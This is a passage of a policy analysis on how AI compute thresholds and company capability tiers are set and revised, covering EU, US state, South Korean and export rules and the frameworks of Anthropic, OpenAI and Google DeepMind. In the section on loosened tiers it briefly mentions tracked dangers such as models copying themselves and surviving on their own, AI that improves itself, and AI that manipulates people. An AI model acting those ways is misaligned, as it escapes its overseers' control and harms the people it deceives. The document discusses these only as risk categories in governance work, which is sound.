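These counts are approximate, since GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points and Epoch AI does not score every model. They also measure ability rather than compute, so some of the fourteen companies may have stayed below 10^25 FLOP. But the counts have moved in the direction the forecasts predicted. Fourteen companies are still few enough for a regulator to deal with individually, so the premise that few developers cross the threshold has weakened but not reversed.

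The growing supply of computing power suggests that the number of models with a given ability will keep rising. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. At 3.3-fold a year, total capacity grows 36-fold in three years. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls 27-fold in that time, the world could train almost a thousand times as many models of that ability.

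Regulators can probably still anticipate the largest training runs. Barnett notes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of it since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In the April 2026 paper on hardware, Ansari describes software that distinguishes AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, based on signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer splits a run among several cloud companies. Some chips are also already hidden from regulators. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

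The premise that large training runs can be seen in advance has held for the frontier. It is weaker for any fixed level of capability, because the training run needed to reach that level gets smaller each year. A regulator could overlook a thousand chips working for two weeks far more easily than 100,000 working together for months.

### The largest developers still lead

So far, small developers have not overtaken large ones. If training compute had stopped mattering, they should have done so at least occasionally. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record from March 2023 to June 2026. By early August 2026, the best score from any other developer was 157, by Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI had passed that level four months before Kimi K3 came out. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

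Models now hold the lead for less time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year, while no later model had led for much more than three months. But the lead mostly passes among the same three companies, so the ranking has stayed about as stable as Heim and Koessler expected.

The leading developers also have more researchers, more money and better data than their rivals, so we cannot tell from their success how much compute alone contributes. A compute threshold can still identify the leading models, because their developers use the most compute. It works less well as a marker of a fixed level of danger, because rivals using less compute reach each level within months.

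### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use such figures to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means that a model gives the correct next token about 17 percent more probability on average. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to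 ten times, depending on how one fits the lines, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's data as confirmation that pre-training still brings improvements. That counts against the 2025 argument that larger pre-training runs had stopped being the main source of progress. But the earlier data support that argument for the years it covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, identified pairs of OpenAI models with similar loss. The scores below come from Epoch AI's index.

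| Models with similar loss | Capability scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126 and 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 129 and 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 138 and 159 | 21 |

Mowshowitz concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The data are somewhat uncertain because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

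The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but hardly changed their loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The writer suspects that each change came when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning.

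If "training" means only pre-training, the premise that capability comes from training went from true to false at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025. If it includes reinforcement learning, the premise is weaker than it was but still mostly true. How a threshold defines training compute therefore determines whether it can capture most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

In 2026 loss fell much faster, but METR researchers saw no matching break in the capability trend on either Epoch AI's index or METR's own, according to Techkoll. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise while loss stays flat. The effect of better pre-training may also take time to appear. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models in November, though the decline in loss has sped up less clearly for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

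METR's analysis tracks loss over time, not against compute, so it doesn't directly show how well compute works as a proxy. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute brings ever smaller reductions in loss. A sevenfold acceleration therefore suggests a burst of extra compute, better methods, or both. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz stresses efficiency instead, and therefore thinks loss is a better guide than compute.

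If gw is right, part of the fall in loss came from larger runs, which a compute threshold would register. If efficiency gains caused most of it, OpenAI's models improved much more than their training compute grew, and a threshold would have understated the change. Either way, the premise that compute predicts capability has drifted, since a given amount of compute produces more capability every year. It has not reversed, which would mean that models trained with more compute were generally no better than others of the same year, or were worse. To measure the drift, a regulator would need each model's training compute, loss and test scores, with reinforcement learning counted separately.

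## What AI laws say about revising their thresholds, and what has been done

A given amount of training compute produces more capability every year, so a fixed threshold needs regular correction. The EU requires its executive, the European Commission, to correct its threshold but sets no date. California requires yearly advice and leaves the decision to its legislature, while South Korea set its threshold in a decree that the Cabinet can change. An American export rule of January 2025 included a threshold that would have changed automatically, but the government withdrew the rule before companies had to follow it.

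### The EU's duty without a deadline

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the first, regulators presume that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, openly using compute as a proxy for capability, which is the legal test.

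Under the same article, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. By contrast, a 2012 EU law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and germs) required the Commission to define by December 2013 which substances disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and an EU court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. Even then, the definition took until 2017. A government suing over the AI threshold would have a harder case, because it would first have to prove that a change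 had become necessary.

The clause also leaves open whether to raise or lower the threshold. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to act, but as Heim and Koessler noted, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. The EU would have to lower it far below 10^25 to keep covering models as capable as those it covered at first, and raise it to cover only the leading developers. Under the 2025 forecast of model counts, a threshold of 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028. Either change could be said to reflect the state of the art, so the Commission has to decide the threshold's purpose before it can choose a number.

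The Commission's power is wider than the one American officials had over the old supercomputer limits, which they could raise but believed they could not replace. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute. But Article 51 does not mention removing the compute presumption, and removing it would probably take a new law. If compute stopped indicating capability, the Commission could in principle set the threshold so high that no model reached it and rely on its other powers, though that would be an odd way to reflect the state of the art.

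The Commission has also set some numbers without a delegated act. In its guidelines of July 2025, it uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. It also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission can change its guidelines quickly, but they only explain how it reads the law and cannot alter the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the law's text.

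### Dangerous models below the line and harmless ones above it

The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It judges the model by criteria in an annex to the act, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission explains that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

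The Commission's power to designate individual models is the EU's best protection against training compute becoming a poor proxy for risk. If tests showed that a small model distilled from Llama 3 405B could do serious harm, the Commission could designate it even though its training compute was far below the threshold. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can also change the designation criteria by delegated act. For example, it could add inference compute without new legislation.

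But models are designated one at a time, and somebody has to notice each one first. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or of learning that it will. A developer below the threshold has to notify only if other evidence shows that its model has high-impact capabilities. The developer is the first to see that evidence and has little reason to look for it. The scientific panel is meant to help, but it started late. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the panel's 60 members had only recently met for the first time. By then, the duties on these models had applied for a year.

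A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays covered. This procedure suits a model with an unusual purpose, such as one trained with a lot of compute for a narrow scientific task. It works much less well for correcting an outdated threshold, because the argument that 10^25 FLOP is now an ordinary amount of compute would apply to hundreds of models and wouldn't depend on the specific characteristics of one.

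The rules for reassessment are also uneven. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model is covered because of its compute. A model like GPT-4, which was the world's leading model in 2023 and has since been matched by more than a dozen developers, could therefore stay on the list for as long as the compute threshold is unchanged.

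### How quickly the number could change

Once the Commission decides to act, the procedure is fairly quick. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, it must first consult experts from the member states. It then adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three. The change takes effect sooner if both say they will not object.

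The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months at the low estimate of efficiency gains, and by a factor of 4 at the middle estimate. A new threshold would be slightly out of date by the time it applied, but a sensible margin could allow for that. The procedure itself would not leave the threshold out of date for years.

The Commission's power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 but, unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews by default. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the end of October 2028. The power is then extended for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. Either can also revoke it at any time. If nobody acts, the threshold also stays the same.

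The 2028 report may be the first time the Commission has to explain publicly why it has or has not used the power. But the report covers the whole delegation, including eleven other powers, so the Commission could meet the requirement with one sentence about the threshold.

### Reviews of other parts of the act

The act contains a long list of compulsory reviews, but hardly any of them concern the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the timetable:

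| Due | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| By 2 August 2028 | New headings for high-risk uses, transparency duties, the supervision system, the AI Office, energy-efficiency standards, voluntary codes |
| By 2 August 2029 | The whole act |
| By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The first review that must cover the threshold is therefore due in August 2029, five years after the act came into force. If efficiency improved at the low rate throughout, a developer could by then match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what GPT-3 took. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would become about a thousand times bigger over those five years. Neither projection is very reliable, but five years is a long time to wait for a required review of a threshold that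 both trends affect.

The Commission must also propose amendments "if necessary" in the light of new technology, which adds another duty without a date.

The yearly review may already have affected the part of the act it covers. In July 2026 the EU amended the list of prohibited practices to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amending law mentions that the list is subject to review. Public anger about "nudification" apps was probably the main cause, so the amendment is weak evidence that scheduled reviews lead to action. Still, something similar has happened in American copyright law, where the section reviewed every three years has kept changing and the section without a scheduled review has not.

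### The 2025 study of the threshold

The Commission has had expert advice on a better arrangement since 2025. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, brought together outside specialists between September 2024 and June 2025 and published six studies in October 2025. Lennart Heim, who had defended compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler in 2024, co-wrote the study on compute.

In a published summary in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the threshold at regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing it in between. This would add a review date, which Article 51 lacks. In the summary, they do not propose that a review should change the threshold automatically, so officials would still have to decide to change it.

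The study also examines whether regulators can trust the compute figures they receive. Erben and colleagues compare two ways to estimate training compute. One is the usual formula based on parameters and training tokens, and the other is based on the hardware used. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 50 days at 40 percent of their full speed of 10^15 operations a second. That makes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reports a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens, the first method gives the same figure, and the regulator has some reason to believe it. If the developer reports a tenth as many tokens, the first method gives only a tenth of the hardware estimate, and somebody should ask what else the chips were used for.

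The study's methods of verification include comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, well before the model exists. They also see a need for standard methods of estimating compute, especially for complex designs such as mixture-of-experts models. In October 2026 the Commission had still not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

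Regular reviews of the threshold would correct for drift. If the forecast reverses, two of the other studies may be more useful. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly, and the other looks at a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, as a sign of systemic risk. Either could give the Commission an alternative to compute.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has discussed updating the threshold since at least July 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the news service MLex, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal.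 The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

In February 2026 an internal Commission document set priorities for the year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the criteria for designating systemic-risk models were among the items the Commission moved down the list. LexisNexis' headline summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), puts a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. If both accounts are right, the Commission chose to review the threshold first and the alternatives to it later. That order is natural for an office with limited staff, but revising the threshold works only for drift.

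By April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months and noted that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. One reason to wait is that companies had spent a year preparing for rules based on 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold that changes often is hard to plan around. Raising it would also exempt some developers just before the Commission gained the power to fine them, which would be awkward if their models later caused harm.

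The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not amend Articles 51, 52 or 112. It restated the full list of the Commission's delegated powers, which still includes the power over the threshold, without a deadline.

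Legislators were evidently able to set deadlines, because the same amendment gives the Commission a new power to relax some duties that overlap with product safety law and requires it to adopt delegated acts under that power by 2 August 2027. They were also able to act quickly. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Technical standards for those rules were late, and thousands of companies faced a duty they could not easily meet. The threshold had no such deadline, and leaving it unchanged did not cause an immediate crisis.

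Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained more time. Raposo is criticizing the heavy demands on high-risk systems, but the description fits the threshold at least as well. On 2 August 2026 the Commission began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models, with the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### Advice in California, and a new office in New York

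California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so it covers the kind of training that brought most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

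The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can propose a different measure as well as a different number, a broader remit than the Librarian of Congress has over copyright locks. But it only advises, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to change the definitions. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first report is due.

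The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These sensible requirements all favour compute. A test of dangerous capabilities is probably closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can run it before the model exists. If compute became a poor guide to capability, the department would have to recommend a measure that meets these requirements less well.

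SB 53 records a way in which its premises may fail, which is unusual for a statute. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation. In Dewar's terms, this is an important assumption with a vulnerability attached, but it lacks a signpost because the finding does not specify what evidence would show that these models had begun to pose such a risk.

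New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed a known weakness of compute thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act uses California's revenue test of $500 million.

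The amendments also set up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. The office could notice that the threshold no longer works, but changing it would take another vote because the number is in the statute. Two large states have the same definition, which is convenient for developers but gives each state a reason to wait for the other before changing it.

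### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks when a system's total training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is one of the easiest to change because it is set by decree. The Cabinet can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, normally after at least 40 days of public notice. Replacing training compute as the measure would be harder, because the act itself refers to it. The added conditions let officials leave out a model that has passed the threshold but is no longer remarkable. They don't let officials include a dangerous model that took less compute, which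 the EU can do by designation.

### A threshold that would have moved by itself

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

The starting threshold was 10^26 operations, about double what it had taken to train the most advanced models of the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model.

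Restricting the export of a closed model achieves little if a foreign laboratory can download an open-weight model that is just as good. Goodman and colleagues reasoned the same way about supercomputers in their 1995 study, with the fastest computer that governments could not control in place of the best open-weight model.

The threshold would therefore have been 10^26 operations or the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. If a company had released an open-weight model that took 4 × 10^26 operations, and nobody could match it with less, closed models below 4 × 10^26 would have stopped needing a licence that day, without any official having to act. This rule would have responded to the market far better than the supercomputer limits did.

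It would be hard to apply, though, because somebody must work out the minimum compute needed to match the open-weight model, and that amount falls as methods improve. At the low estimate of how fast they improve, a developer could match the model one year later with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would still be somewhat above its starting level of 10^26. At the high estimate, 7 × 10^24 operations would be enough, and the threshold would return to 10^26. A company deciding whether to apply for a licence would need to know which estimate was right, and researchers' estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

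Also, the trigger could only raise the threshold, not lower it. A closed model that was better than every open one but took fewer than 10^26 operations to train would never have needed a licence, and the rule had nothing like the EU's power of designation. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that the drafters did consider work done after the main training run. Approved foreign data centres could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 percent of the compute used to train it. They could also run models for customers, and officials would restrict this only if they put equivalent limits on data centres in the United States.

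A similar test applied to companies that took an open-weight model and trained it further in private. They needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the model's total. For example, a company whose finished model took 4 × 10^26 operations in total would need a licence only if it had done more than 10^26 of them itself. This exempted small modifications, on the assumption that a small amount of extra training adds little capability. Reinforcement learning has made that assumption less certain.

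Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Both objections were mainly about chips, so we can learn very little from the withdrawal about whether the moving threshold would have worked.

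### The chip limits

The limits on AI chips are the one case where officials have replaced a measure quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with the same processing speed and a slower connection. A year later the department dropped the connection threshold and added a limit on "performance density", the processing power per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many smaller chips. Buyers had similarly got round the old supercomputer limits by clustering computers, but officials took years to replace that measure.

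No statute specified which measure the department had to use, so it could revise the rules without Congress. It also published them as "interim final" rules, which let it enforce them before the public comment period ended. It did this partly to prevent buyers from stockpiling chips, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. The department changed the technical specifications again in 2024 and told GAO that it planned further updates as needed. Companies complained that the rules were unclear, which is a predictable result of changing them so often.

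The purpose of the limits has also changed. For decades the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, so officials raised export limits as computers improved. In September 2022 the national security adviser announced that the aim was now as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit serves that aim as it ages, because the gap between what China may buy and the best available chip grows every year.

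The goal changed again under President Trump. In January 2026 the department began to consider exports of certain more powerful chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. In November it extended licensing to chips for data centres, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This closes a gap that no chip threshold could, because Chinese developers had been renting the chips abroad without importing them.

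### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law with a compute threshold for AI models. By early December 2026 it had three main proposals to regulate the most advanced models, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that judges each model can partly make up for a poor threshold, but it still needs a rule for which developers must apply.

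Most of the measures in SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. At the low estimate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in that time, so any compute threshold Congress wrote into the bill would be out of date before it was first used.

### Who can change what

The table compares the rules in force with the withdrawn Diffusion Rule. "Measure" means the thing that the rule counts, such as training compute.

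| Rule | Who may act | How fast | Can the measure change? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No date to start; usually three to six months after adoption | Partly: the Commission can add indicators | Still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| EU designation | Commission, alone or after an expert alert | No date | Yes: several criteria, which the Commission can amend | Work on criteria given low priority for 2026 |
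| California, SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice | About a year after a report | Yes | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature | No date | Yes | Legislature narrowed the original definition |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Cabinet, by decree | A few months | No: the act specifies training compute | Level first set at 10^26 |
| Diffusion Rule, model weights | Nobody: the threshold moves by itself | When a better open-weight model appears | No | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
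| American chip limits | Commerce Department | At once, by interim final rule | Yes | Changed repeatedly, including a new measure in 2023 |

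## Capability tiers in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have also written rules for themselves, based on what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. California now requires the largest developers to publish theirs, but the companies still decide what goes into them.

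### How a tier works

A capability tier is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stated safeguards. The first tier in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause a catastrophe. In outline, a tier like this works as follows:

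1. The company describes the danger in words.
2. Its staff choose tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to manage, and test the model on them.
3. If the model does badly, the company concludes that it is below the tier. If the model does well, or the results leave the company unsure, it treats the model as having reached the tier.
4. The company applies the safeguards. For this tier, Anthropic runs software that blocks dangerous answers, limits who can get an exemption, and guards the model's weights against theft.

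The third step requires showing that a model is safe, so more models should come under the safeguards when a test's results are no longer clear. By contrast, a compute threshold continues to exempt every model below it even after it stops tracking danger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The three companies' lists differ. Anthropic's four tiers, for example, do not include one for cyberattacks.

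Anthropic's highest tier is about AI research. The company counts the tier as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The tier is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain.

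### Who may change a tier

Each company can redefine its tiers, and no outsider has a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the section thin and concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

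The public gets little notice of changes to these frameworks. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of the changes. California's SB 53 gives large developers up to 30 days after a significant change to publish the revised framework and their reasons. Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

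Several changes have loosened tiers. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its tier for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and preparation. It no longer thought the ability called for stronger safeguards at that level. On 14 May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but a company can't expect outsiders to take its reason on trust when it relaxes a requirement the week before the requirement takes effect.

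In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the research tier so that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet it, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the tier was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. Anthropic admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. American officials once left a supercomputer limit unchanged for three and a half years, but companies have the opposite problem because they can change the number, the measure and the goal in a single document.

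### A revision at each company

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

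Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more open. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees.

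Critics focused on the promise to pause, which Anthropic had dropped. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed about whether anyone had promised to pause alone. One pointed out that early accounts of such policies discussed escape clauses. Another replied that "if needed, we will delay" would be an odd way to say "unless others do not". The 2025 policy did have a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but the new version turns that exception into the rule.

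In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. The first version had tiers for persuasion, the highest of which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies should deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that much of the answer had to come from society but thought OpenAI should still track the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new version as a whole. It finds the structure more sensible than before but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

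Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google's framework would cover more kinds of risk, including AI that manipulates people on a scale that could cause severe harm, and described this as an evidence-based way to stay ahead of emerging dangers. The April 2026 revision then raised the standard of security against theft and added another kind of capability level. The outside analysis welcomed both changes. Google had thus added much the same danger that another company had dropped, so a model's tier depends partly on who built it.

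### If a rival has no safeguards

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released an equally dangerous model with no protections. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), attributed the clause to commercial pressure. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google likewise made its adoption of some measures depend on what other companies did.

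Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a model at the research tier, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close. The other is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases but does not promise one.

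As with supercomputers, a restriction achieves little if people can get the same thing elsewhere. The president had to justify that judgement to Congress, but under these frameworks each company judges its own competitors, often with little information and with a commercial reason to think badly of their safeguards. OpenAI's clause is better drafted in one respect because it applies only after a rival has released something.

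### Can a test rule out a danger?

Capability tiers depend on three premises: that tests can show a danger is absent, that developers reach the tiers one by one with time to prepare for each, and that the safeguards exist when they are required.

A model can fail a test repeatedly and still have the skill being tested. A model that completes a hacking task in one attempt out of ten will fail thirty times in a row about 4 percent of the time. A tester could then conclude that it lacks the skill, though a user who kept trying would probably succeed. Companies therefore need a wide margin between what a model does in tests and the level of capability that worries them, and this margin shrinks as models improve.

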